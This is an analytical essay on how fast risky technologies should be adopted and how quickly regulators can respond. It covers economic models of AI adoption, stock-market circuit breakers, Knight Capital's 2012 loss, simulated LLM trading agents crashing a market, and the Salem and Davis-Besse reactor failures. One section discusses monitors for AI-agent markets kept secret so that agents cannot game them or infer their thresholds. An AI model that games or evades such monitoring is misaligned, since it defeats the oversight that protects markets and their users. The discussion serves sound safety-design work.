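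Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but people learn by waiting. In the paper's numerical example, the chance is 20 percent, and a disaster, if there is to be one, arrives after 20 years on average. Every quiet year is mildly good news. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 quiet years and 3 percent after 40. A sector should switch when

*yearly gain from switching > μ × λ × η × L*

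where *μ* is the current chance that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive (5 percent), *η* is the chance that the sector would be stuck (one half), and *L* is the total future loss to a sector that is stuck. If the new technology improves by 0.6 percentage points a year more than the old one, a sector in which a disaster would do damage equal to its output should wait about 18 years. One in which the damage would be three times its output should wait about 35. The whole economy takes about 40 years to switch.

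In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. If the new technology improves 1.8 points a year faster than the old one, full adoption takes almost 60 years. If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, the result reverses, and faster improvement calls for faster adoption.

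Companies in this model switch to the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax tailored to each sector would correct that. A single tax for all sectors delays every sector but can't change which goes first, which is a problem if the most dangerous uses are also the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve the outcome by barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, but for the barred sectors it works like a licensing requirement with no licences available until that date.

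Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion with a two-period model. Using AI brings a benefit *b* but may also do larger damage *d*. The chance that AI is harmful is again *μ*. If it is harmful, people discover this only by using it, and the more they use it in the first period, the more likely they are to find out before the second.

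Take *b* = 1 and *d* = 4, and count the second period at 90 percent of the first. If use taught nothing, adopting AI would be worthwhile only if *μ* were below 25 percent. But suppose that full use reveals the truth and that people can stop. The expected payoff is then

*b − μd + 0.9(1 − μ)b*

which is positive whenever *μ* is below about 39 percent. (The manuscript's own threshold contains a sign error; this one follows from its payoff formula.) Between 25 and 39 percent, society should expect to lose in the first period and adopt AI anyway, because it is buying information.

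If nobody can undo adoption, the chance to learn can lead a government to adopt either less AI at first or more, depending on *μ*. Full adoption is best only if *μ* is below about 15 percent, so an optimistic government slows down. At 27 percent, a government that could learn nothing would refuse AI, but one that can learn should start with a bit under half of the possible uses.

The two models differ on whether people can discover a harm without widespread use. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that learning takes the same time however many sectors have switched, arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread use. Gans calls this "lab learning". Reversibility also matters. When Gans puts lab learning into the two-period model and lets people undo adoption, learning gives no reason to speed up or delay adoption.

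Which assumption is right depends on the harm. Testers can find out in a laboratory whether a model can write software that breaks into a power company, and releasing it to find out would be reckless, but they can't learn in a laboratory what ten years of AI homework help does to a generation of students. Gans points out that laboratory tests detect direct effects but miss how people and institutions adjust. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption therefore better fits abrupt failures that come from a dangerous ability, and Gans's better fits slow social harms.

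Slow harms may also be impossible to reverse, so their slowness doesn't make fast adoption right. In schools, the harm appears only through use, and use is hard to undo. It is probably sensible to try AI in some schools while others keep their old teaching and exams, which preserves a way back and something to compare the results with.

### What a short trial can reveal

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study trials of this kind as an alternative to charging for harm. They find, as Shavell did, that charging after harm occurs works only if the developer pays in full, which it doesn't when its payment is capped at its revenue. Charging for expected harm in advance avoids this problem. But if developers are more optimistic than the regulator, the charge has to correct for the difference, so developers can lower the charge by pretending to be pessimistic.

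Guerreiro and colleagues therefore turn to an approval system like the one for new medicines. The regulator can require a developer to release a product to a small group first, then decide whether to allow a wider release. This matters most for products of middling risk, which a developer would release without a test that society needs. Society and the developer would both want a very safe product released at once, and the developer would want to test a very risky one anyway. Even with approval, developers may invest in products that are riskier than society would like. The ability to withdraw a bad product may also lead a planner to develop more novel products.

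Everything depends on what the trial reveals. In the model,

*harm in the short run = harm in the long run + ξ*

where *ξ* is a random error that averages zero. A trial can overstate the harm or understate it, but it is right on average. Guerreiro and colleagues include the error because the full consequences of AI may emerge only over the long run. An error that averages zero can't represent that. When a harm has a long latency, short trials are wrong in the same direction every time, because they miss the harm that has yet to appear.

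Suppose an AI companion will eventually cause depression in 1 percent of its users, after an average delay of ten years, and that anyone in that 1 percent who is not yet depressed has the same chance of becoming so each month. A six-month trial would catch about 5 percent of these cases. Among 10,000 users, that is five extra cases. If 500 people in such a group would become depressed anyway, give or take about 20, the trial could not detect five more. With a million users, there would be nearly 500 extra cases, perhaps enough to detect against a well-known background rate. The larger trial would reduce random error, but it would still put the risk at about 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 100, because most cases would appear after it ended.

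Rare abrupt failures are different, because heavier use can reveal them sooner. If a fault strikes once in a million uses, a trial in which 10,000 people use the system 100 times each has a 63 percent chance of triggering it. Running the trial with ten times as many people would make discovery almost certain. Such trials are suitable only if the fault can do no more than local damage, since a system capable of bringing down a power grid might do so with just one user. A system that dangerous has to be tested before any release.

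A regulator who understands these limits will learn very little from a clean result on a slow harm. Suppose the regulator initially puts the chance that a product is harmful at 20 percent. A clean result lowers that chance to about 1 percent if the test would catch the harm 95 percent of the time, but only to 19 percent if it would catch the harm 5 percent of the time. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, uncertainty can remain after a test, and enough of it can keep a product off the market. For slow harms, that could mean refusing almost all products, including good ones.

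A better answer is to make approval temporary and keep monitoring for harm after the trial ends. The regulator would compare early users with people who never used the product, and the company would have to reapply after, say, two years and five years. The regulator would also have the right to withdraw approval. It could look for early warning signs, such as users seeing less of their friends, although someone has to show that those signs predict the harm.

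### The missing response time

None of these models treats the regulator's response time as a separate variable. Weitzman comes close in his discussion, where he observes that the choice between a price and a limit matters only because an order stays in force until somebody revises it. If governments could adjust continuously and firms reacted at once, the reasons in his formula for preferring one to the other would no longer apply. Newell and Pizer vary how long a policy lasts, between one year and forty, but not how long the regulator takes to notice a problem and act.

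In *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, Pizer and Prest (2016) model an actual delay, with the government responding to what firms know one period later. The delay changes Weitzman's result. If firms can trade permits across periods and the government sets each new policy to do the most good, limits always do better than prices, however flat the damage curve. Prices can do better again if politics drives the updates. For climate policy, Pizer and Prest put the advantage of tradable limits at $2 billion over five years, and more if updates come less often. But the delay in their model is always one period, whether a period stands for a week or a decade.

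The AI models are less explicit about how long a response takes. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, every sector that can go back to the old technology does so as soon as disaster strikes. In the models by Gans and by Guerreiro and colleagues, people respond at the start of the second period. Gans recommends institutions that react faster, such as government-licensed private regulators, but Gans's model does not include their speed.

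In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, a sector that needs five years to switch back loses only about 7 percent as much as one that is stuck for good, so a slow response hardly changes the case for waiting. An abrupt failure matters much more. If the same total loss came before anyone could switch, every sector would in effect be stuck, and the one that should have waited 35 years should wait about 45.

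Gans's argument for speed is more sensitive. Let the earlier example run indefinitely, with each period lasting a year, and suppose that people need *k* years to discover the harm and stop it. Full adoption is then better than none if

*μ < b / (b + (d − b)(1 − 0.9^k))*

With a response time of one year, adoption is worthwhile up to a 77 percent chance of harm. At five years the limit is 45 percent, and at ten years 34 percent. If nobody ever responds, the limit is 25 percent, the same as if people learned nothing from using the system. For an abrupt failure that does the same total damage at once, the limit is about 20 percent, even if people can switch the system off the next day.

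## Stock markets: automatic trading halts and their side effects

Stock exchanges have had to set specific numbers for the response time that the economic models leave out. An exchange that installs a circuit breaker must decide in advance how far prices may fall before trading stops, how long the stop lasts and what happens afterwards. American exchanges have revised these rules several times since 1988, usually after a day when the existing ones worked badly.

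A trading halt is meant only to slow a fall, since prices sometimes should fall. It gives potential buyers time to notice that shares have become cheap and to find the money. Without a halt, if sellers flood the market within five minutes, those buyers may arrive too late, and prices can drop much further than the news justifies.

### Thresholds that went out of date

On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell almost 23 percent. The next day, heavy selling stopped trading in one stock after another, and several options and futures exchanges suspended trading without coordinating. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a staff report from the American regulators of futures and shares, traces today's halts to that week. In January 1988, a presidential task force under Nicholas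 Brady argued that a bad enough crash would stop trading either through halts the exchanges had agreed on beforehand or through "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

That October, the exchanges agreed to stop all trading for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day and for two hours if it fell 400. These thresholds were then about 12 and 20 percent of the Dow, and the officials who proposed them wanted quarterly reviews to keep them at those percentages. But the Dow more than tripled over the next nine years, while the thresholds rose only to 350 and 550 points.

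The rule first stopped trading on 27 October 1997. The Dow had fallen 350 points by 2:36 p.m., which triggered a half-hour halt. Trading resumed at 3:06, the index fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, and the exchanges closed for the day. The thresholds were fixed in points, and by 1997 they amounted to falls of only 4.5 and 7.1 percent. Regulators and exchanges later agreed that the fall had not justified closing early, so this was close to a false halt, caused by outdated thresholds. The Dow also fell about seven times as fast after the halt as before it, perhaps because traders were hurrying to sell before the index reached the second threshold.

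In 1998, the exchanges switched to percentage thresholds, halting trading after falls of 10, 20 and 30 percent. They also relaxed the rules for late in the day, when a halt could keep the market from closing normally. After 2:30 p.m., a 10 percent fall would no longer stop trading.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, traders were already anxious about Greek government debt when a fund manager's program began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts at 2:32 p.m. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. The program sent more sell orders as trading volume rose, according to CNN Money (2010). It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, the trade publication FOW reported in *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

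From 2:40, the main share indexes fell by more than 5 percent in five minutes. At its lowest, the Dow was 9.2 percent below the previous day's close. The first threshold for a market-wide halt was a 10 percent fall, but at that hour only a 20 percent fall would have stopped trading, by closing the market until the next day.

At 2:45:28, a smaller safeguard did take effect when the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically stopped trading in E-minis for five seconds. Many investors leave stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a chosen level. One investor's sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next investor's order. CME's system checks whether the latest trade would set off a chain of these orders that would move the price by more than six points. If so, it pauses trading to give buyers time to place new orders. The pause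 therefore comes before the worst of the fall, whereas the market-wide rule takes effect only after prices have dropped.

The E-mini had fallen as low as 1,056 points, but it was back at 1,096 by 2:50 and at 1,118 by 2:53. CME Group (2010) credits its pause with the recovery, though it has an obvious interest in doing so. The timing supports the claim, as does the fact that prices were rising before the fund manager's program, the original source of the selling, stopped at 2:51. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, reported that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, although far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before. But no one can test what would have happened without the pause, and bargain hunters might have returned anyway.

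The pause did less for individual shares. All but one of the 30 companies in the Dow reached their lowest share price when E-mini trading resumed or later. Procter & Gamble was down 36 percent at 2:47:15, and some other securities traded at a penny. The New York Stock Exchange had its own way of slowing trading in a falling stock, but orders could go to another exchange that had not slowed down. The regulators' staff heard conflicting accounts of whether the slowdown had driven buyers away or helped attract them.

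Exchanges later cancelled trades at prices 60 percent or more below the 2:40 level. They left in place about 87,000 sales, worth $656 million, at prices between 10 and 60 percent below that level.

### The current American rules

In June 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a five-minute trading pause for any stock whose price moved 10 percent within five minutes, CNN Money reported. In May 2012, the SEC approved the two-layer system now in force, which its *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* describes.

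The first layer stops the whole market when the S&P 500 falls far enough below its previous close. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), a law firm's summary, gives three levels:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13 percent | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20 percent | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

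The 7 and 13 percent levels can each stop trading only once a day. If the index falls 7 percent, recovers and drops back to that level, trading continues unless the loss reaches 13 percent.

The second layer, called Limit Up-Limit Down, covers single stocks. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, describes it in *Guardrails for Market Volatility*. The exchanges continually calculate a stock's average price over the past five minutes and set a band around it, 5 percent either way for most large companies. If the average is $100, nobody may trade below $95 or above $105. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes.

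The band follows the average, so it catches sudden moves but misses steady ones. Suppose a $100 stock loses $1.50 every minute. The five-minute average lags the price by about two and a half minutes, so it is never more than about $3.75 above it. After ten minutes the stock has lost 15 percent without touching its band.

### Three tests

On 24 August 2015, share prices plunged at the opening after heavy losses in China. The S&P 500 fell by about 5 percent, too little for a market-wide halt, but SEC staff later counted 1,278 halts in 471 stocks and funds. Most of the trouble was in exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that investors can trade like a single share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket. Each halt followed the rules, but with some of the underlying shares halted or not yet open, traders couldn't tell what the basket was worth, and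 fund prices fell much further than the shares inside. Some halts then interrupted prices as they recovered.

China's market-wide circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a 5 percent fall in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. The index crossed both thresholds on the first day. On 7 January, it was down 5 percent within 15 minutes of the opening, and it reached 7 percent about two minutes after trading resumed. The authorities suspended the rule that evening. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to steady the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility and speculation.

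The American market-wide rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. Each halt came after the S&P 500 had fallen 7 percent. The fall did not reach 13 percent on any of those days, although the index closed down 12 percent on the 16th. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, though its members had helped to design and run the system. The New York Stock Exchange then asked to make the rule permanent, in a proposal that SEC (2021) published. Nobody knows how prices would have moved without the halts, but trading resumed in an orderly way each time, which it had not done in China.

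### The magnet effect

Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it, and their selling can trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the price seems drawn towards the threshold. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, liken such selling to a bank run.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows how the effect can arise even when every trader is rational. In the model, investors who are more optimistic about a stock borrow money to buy more of it. This is safe enough as long as they can sell quickly when bad news arrives. During a halt they can't sell, and a large enough loss would ruin them, so they have to cut their holdings before the halt begins. The only buyers left are the pessimists, who will pay only a low price. Since everyone can foresee this, the price starts to drop as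 soon as a halt becomes likely. Volatility and trading volume jump near the threshold, and the halt becomes more probable than if traders had ignored it. An earlier draft of the paper also found that the circuit breaker tends to lower share prices overall.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the process reinforces itself. Suppose a halt would leave the stock with pessimists who value it at $10 less, and each $1 fall in the price raises the chance of a halt by 5 percentage points. If bad news lowers the price by $1, the higher chance of a halt lowers it by another 50 cents. That fall lowers it by a further 25 cents, and so on, for a total fall of $2. If each $1 fall instead raised the chance by 10 points, it would cause another $1 fall, and the price would keep falling until the halt came.

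The evidence for a magnet effect is mixed. The data Chen and colleagues examined support the model's predictions. In Taiwan, where exchanges limit how far a stock can move in a day, Cho and colleagues (2003) found that prices sped up as they neared the upper limit, but found only weak signs of this near the lower one. In Spain, where a stock that reaches its limit goes into a short auction, Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect. The working group that reviewed March 2020 reported no significant effect either. But three of the four halts that month came within about five minutes of the opening, because bad overnight news had already pushed prices down. Only the halt on 18 March came midday, when traders had time to see it coming, so March 2020 offers little more than one useful test.

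These findings are consistent if the effect depends on how much a halt would harm the people caught in it. A Spanish seller who fails to sell before the limit is reached waits a few minutes for an auction. A Chinese seller who held on after the first halt in 2016 risked being unable to sell until the next day if the index fell just two more points. In New York, the first halt comes after a 7 percent fall and the second after 13 percent, each lasting 15 minutes, and the market closes for the day only after a 20 percent fall. Short halts with widely spaced thresholds are therefore probably safer than long halts with thresholds set close together.

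### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, reconstructs how Knight lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012.

The fault lay in Knight's order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In late July 2012, Knight installed new software that reused the setting that turned on Power Peg for something else. A technician didn't install the software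 on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system began emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alarms, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth kept buying and selling because it received no signal that the customers' orders were complete. Senior staff noticed almost at once that a large position was building in an internal account. But the monitoring screen did not display the account's limit, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when volume was high. Staff couldn't quickly tell where the trades were coming from, so they looked for the fault while the router went on trading. At one point they tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven working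 servers, which switched on Power Peg there too.

The orders stopped after about 45 minutes. The router had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares that it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion that it didn't own. The loss averages $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second, over the 45 minutes. The actual rate may have varied, since Knight realised the loss as it got rid of the positions and the SEC's order gives no minute-by-minute figures.

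Knight's staff noticed the problem quickly but spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do. At the average rate of loss, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. People could have prevented most of the harm, so this was not strictly an abrupt failure. But they tried to repair the router before turning it off, and Knight had no procedure specifying when to disconnect it.

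A rule meant to prevent this was already in force. Since July 2011, the SEC's market access rule had required brokers to have automatic controls that block mistaken orders and orders above a preset financial limit. Knight had given the internal account a limit of $2 million but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. A connected limit would have worked extremely fast. If the unwanted positions grew steadily and each dollar of them lost the same amount, different limits would have had these effects:

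| Limit on unwanted positions | Time until the router stops | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $0.14 million |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $500 million | 3 minutes 23 seconds | $35 million |
| None (what happened) | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The account also held positions from other sources, so a $2 million limit might have caused false halts. But even a $100 million limit would have prevented more than 98 percent of the loss.

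The rule failed because Knight judged its own compliance. Its staff listed the controls they had and checked that these worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate that didn't state that the firm complied. An outside inspector who asked to see the router stop at its limit would have discovered within minutes that it couldn't. The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have caught the server that had been missed.

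Trading halts on the exchanges could have done little. Knight was buying some stocks and selling others in nearly equal amounts, so its trades largely cancelled out in the index that triggers a market-wide halt. If one stock had been paused, the router could have kept trading the other 153. Monitoring had a much better chance of preventing the losses, because the emails would have given Knight 89 minutes to find the fault before it could cost anything, if somebody had been responsible for reading them.

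Fourteen months later, Knight paid a $12 million fine in what SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The fine equalled about 70 seconds of Knight's losses. A bigger fine would probably not have made Knight more careful beforehand, because the firm already stood to bear nearly the whole cost of its mistake. Knight had badly misjudged the risk, and Shavell's model favours safety rules over liability in such cases.

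Knight had also had a near miss in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not ask whether others could send mistaken orders. The weakness in Weil's proposal to charge companies for near misses is that a company can pay for one in full and still learn only how to prevent the same accident, as Knight did.

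### Halts for markets of AI agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes circuit breakers for markets in which AI agents buy services from one another. Automatic monitors would watch for warning signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents or one group taking over most of a resource. The first response would be local, such as higher fees or a cap on a fast-moving agent's requests, and the last would be a pause of all non-essential activity. The market would fully reopen only after somebody had worked out what went wrong, whereas a stock exchange resumes trading when a timer runs out. This would guard against restarting a system that is still faulty, as China did twice in one week, but a halt triggered by a false alarm could last for hours.

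Tomašev and colleagues would also hide the monitoring details from the agents to stop them from gaming it. This might weaken the magnet effect, since agents can't rush to act before a threshold they don't know, but it would not remove the effect if they could work out the threshold from past halts. Secrecy also makes it harder for honest users to prepare for a halt.

A full pause requires somebody with the power to impose it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that one organisation controls, agents that several organisations run under shared rules, and agents on the open internet, where there is no central authority. A company can stop all its own agents, but on the open internet a halt by one platform may send activity elsewhere, as the slowdown in New York did in 2010.

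AI agents already trade shares for ordinary investors. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, examined 15 published designs for agents built on large language models and found none with a halt that works without input from the model. The most widely used design took more than four minutes to reach a decision.

To find out how much damage this could do, Wang and Saxena first asked three commercial models what to do with 300 shares in various situations. When a fake headline reported that the company was under investigation, two of the models always sold, and the third sold 77 percent of the time. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of the shares. Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in a single $100 stock, with up to 800 agents that behaved like these models. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, and other traders bought whenever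 the price was below the stock's true value.

With 400 agents, the fake headline caused a crash of at least 5 percent in every run, because all the agents sold within four minutes. The price band that real exchanges use never triggered a pause in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, because the five-minute average fell along with the price. A simple rule that automatically froze new orders for ten minutes whenever the price fell unusually far within a minute cut the average fall from about 9.6 percent to 1.1 percent.

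The freeze also caused false halts. In a quiet hour, it stopped 400 agents based on the DeepSeek model an average of 0.6 times. Agents based on Gemini traded more, and it stopped them 2.4 times an hour, or about 24 minutes at ten minutes a halt. A less sensitive threshold reduced this to 1.5 halts an hour.

The simulation has only one stock, and its agents are more alike than real ones would be. When each agent worked on its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13 percent of runs, though 600 still crashed it in 97 percent. The exact numbers are therefore weak evidence about real markets, but the comparison between different kinds of automatic protection is more informative.

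### Stopping an agent or making it sell

Wang and Saxena tested two safeguards that act when an agent has lost 3 percent. One stops the agent from trading and leaves it holding its shares. Agents with this safeguard no longer greatly worsened falls that began elsewhere. The other is a stop-loss order, which sells the agent's shares. When agents used it, 400 of 450 simulated shocks turned into price falls of more than half.

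The market's arithmetic explains the difference. In calm conditions, each share sold lowers the price by $0.0004, so an agent that sells its 300 shares lowers it by 12 cents. If 25 agents sell at once, the price drops by $3, enough to push every agent that bought at $100 over its 3 percent limit. Those agents then sell too, and 400 such sales would lower the price by $48 even before the market thins out, as it does in a crash. The traders who buy below the true value buy too slowly to offset the selling. When the price is $3 too low, they buy only 240 shares a second, fewer than the 300 a single agent sells.

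A stopped agent does not add to the selling, so its loss does not spread to the next agent. To an investor with one agent, the two safeguards look almost equally sensible, and a stop-loss may even seem more prudent because it limits the loss. The danger of a stop-loss appears only when many agents have the same instruction, so testing one agent before release would not reveal it.

Responding faster reduces harm only if the response itself does no damage. In a simulated crash with an outside cause, selling by 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 9.2 to 17.3 percent when they made decisions every four minutes, and to 35.9 percent when they made them every minute.

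Stopping an agent can also hurt the investor, who still owns the shares and will lose more if they keep falling. Wang and Saxena tested this in a simulation where true bad news lowered the stock's value by 8 percent. Without safeguards, the agents sold too far below the new value, and their owners ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held on. But the simulation always includes buyers who know what the stock is worth, and real owners cannot count on that. An agent that stops after making only one of two trades meant to offset each other could also leave its owner with a large unintended risk. Someone has to decide beforehand what condition a halted agent should be left in, just as a nuclear reactor needs a plan for cooling after an automatic shutdown.

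## Two reactor failures, one fast and one slow

Nuclear regulators use all four tools at once. In the United States, nobody may run a commercial reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The first licence lasts 40 years, and the NRC has been granting 20-year extensions. While the reactor runs, instruments compare readings such as pressure and water level with preset limits and shut the reactor down within seconds if a reading passes its limit. NRC resident inspectors work at every plant, and owners must periodically examine parts that age. If an accident harms the public, the owner must pay up to a legal limit, and insurance from the whole industry backs the payment.

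This system came close to failing at two plants. At Salem in New Jersey, the automatic shutdown failed twice within four days in February 1983, and operators had to stop the reactor by hand. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, acid had been eating through the reactor's lid for at least four years before anyone found the hole in March 2002. Neither event hurt anyone. Under the simple rule, the first case needs automatic halts and the second needs monitoring. Both plants had the recommended tool, but it failed at each because nobody followed up on signs that a part was wearing out.

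### Three seconds and 25 seconds at Salem

A reactor makes heat through a chain reaction, which stops when control rods drop into the core. At Salem, an electric current held the rods up. Opening either of two switches, called trip breakers, would cut the current and let the rods fall.

On 22 February 1983, operators were starting up Unit 1 and had reached 20 percent of full power when part of the plant lost electricity. The water level began to fall quickly in the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, an analysis of the two failures, the low water level set off the automatic shutdown signal, but neither breaker opened. About three seconds later the operators, who had seen the water falling, shut the reactor down by hand. Staff then investigated why the operators had stepped in, but did not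 notice that the breakers had failed, and restarted the reactor.

On 25 February, at 12 percent power, the water level fell too low again and both breakers stuck again. This time 25 seconds passed before the operators shut the reactor down. An NRC team arrived the next day. *Salem Restart Status Report* (Dircks, 1983) recounts that the team's questions led the plant's owner to look again at the computer printout from 22 February and discover the first failure. Nobody had noticed it until then, so the plant had relied for three days on an automatic shutdown that did not work.

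If the automatic shutdown failed and nobody acted, the pressure in a Westinghouse reactor such as Salem's would pass the level at which regulators assumed serious damage after about 100 seconds, according to calculations cited in a later Nuclear Regulatory Commission review, *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule*. In two other reactor designs, it would take 70 and 47 seconds. Most of the rise in a Westinghouse reactor would come in a burst of about ten seconds, so an operator watching only the pressure would get very little warning.

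Salem's operators were therefore well within the limit. It also helped that the reactor was at low power and that they were already standing at the right control panel. NRC staff thought it unsafe to count on any operator action in the first ten minutes of an accident, six times the 100 seconds available. The NRC estimated a chance of about 1 in 220 that the two events together would have damaged the core, assuming that operators fail to shut the reactor down in one in ten such emergencies.

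After Salem, the NRC also shortened the time operators needed to decide. Under the plant's old procedure, they had to check that the power had stayed high or the rods had failed to drop before shutting the reactor down by hand. Under the new one, they had to shut it down as soon as the panel showed that an automatic shutdown was due. Dircks accepted that this would cause some unnecessary shutdowns, because an alarm can stay lit after the danger has passed, but he expected them to be about as rare as failures of the automatic system. Knight Capital's staff had no similar instruction to shut down without checking first.

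### Why both breakers stuck

The automatic signal cut the current to a small latch on each breaker. This should have made the latches spring open, but they jammed. The manual switch acted on the same latches and also activated a second device, the shunt trip, which forced the breakers open.

Dircks lists dust, wear, missing lubricant and corrosion from the wrong lubricant among the likely causes. The plant had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers since installing them. When workers did service them in January 1983, they classed the job as unrelated to safety, so nobody had to check its quality.

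There had been warnings. A breaker on Salem's other reactor failed a test in August 1982, and another failed during a real shutdown on 6 January 1983, but its partner opened and stopped the reactor. The second failure prompted the January servicing. Unit 1's breakers then worked properly on 20 February, two days before both stuck.

Testing may even have made the wear worse. Staff tested the latch on each breaker every two months and opened the breakers every week with the shunt trip. The NRC concluded that these tests had been ineffective at finding the fault and that frequent use was the most probable cause of the wear. It had the plant cut the weekly exercise to once a month and time how fast the breakers opened, because a slowing latch can be detected before it sticks.

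Two breakers protect a reactor much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each breaker sticks once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both stick once in a million attempts. If one failure in ten comes from something that affects both, such as neglected lubrication, both stick about once in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often. The same is true when one AI system checks another for dangerous behaviour, because two systems that come from the same model may share a blind spot.

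### The rule on backup shutdown

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) fined the owner $850,000, according to its *Notification of Significant Enforcement Action*. In July 1983, the NRC sent every nuclear plant a letter, *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events*, telling owners to find out why a reactor had shut down before restarting it, to test safety equipment after servicing it, and to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip as well as the latch.

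A broader rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, followed in June 1984 and is still in force. It requires pressurised-water reactors to have separate equipment that cuts off the steam turbine and starts a backup water supply if the shutdown system fails. That keeps the pressure down while operators find another way to stop the reaction. Reactors made by Combustion Engineering and by Babcock and Wilcox also need a second, independent system for dropping the rods. The rule does not require this second system for Westinghouse reactors, including those at Salem, where the accident that led to the rule happened. Westinghouse reactors can generally release more pressure through their valves, so they can better tolerate a failed shutdown.

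According to minutes of a meeting to review the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's findings, W. Kerr questioned the choice of a second system, asking how it matched a problem caused by poor maintenance and poor management. The question was fair, because an owner who neglects one set of breakers may neglect the other too. But a different mechanism will probably not fail in the same week, which gives staff time to discover the neglect.

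The average reactor shut down automatically about four times in 1983, but only about once every two years by the late 1990s. The estimated chance that the shutdown system would fail when needed fell from 1 in 5,000 to roughly 1 in 50,000. At these rates, a hundred reactors would average one failed shutdown every 12 or 13 years before the changes and one every 1,000 years afterwards. The new equipment also cost less than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had expected, largely because it caused fewer false halts.

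As emergency shutdowns became rarer, the shutdown system's reliability became harder to prove. To show with 95 percent confidence that a device fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, an engineer needs about 30,000 attempts without a failure. A hundred reactors that each shut down once every two years provide 50 real attempts a year, so collecting 30,000 would take 600 years. Engineers have to estimate reliability from tests of the individual parts instead, and the NRC's estimates range from about 2 to 57 failures per million attempts. Anyone who builds an emergency stop for AI will face the same difficulty, although switching off a test copy of a program thousands of times is much easier than doing the same to a reactor.

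### The hole in the lid at Davis-Besse

The lid at Davis-Besse was a steel dome six inches thick, with tubes called nozzles passing through it for the control rods. The reactor's cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the reaction but can corrode ordinary steel quickly if it leaks and stays liquid. Several nozzles cracked, water seeped out, and the acid ate a hole the size of a pineapple through the dome. Only a stainless steel lining about a third of an inch thick remained. The lining was meant to resist corrosion, not to hold pressure, and it had begun to bulge.

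No automatic shutdown system could have detected the hole in the reactor's lid, because the pressure stays normal for as long as the lining holds. If the lining had burst, the slow failure would have turned into an abrupt one. The pressure would have dropped and the instruments would have shut the reactor down at once, but emergency pumps would also have had to replace the escaping water. If the pumps had failed, the core would probably have melted, according to the General Accounting Office's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an audit for Congress.

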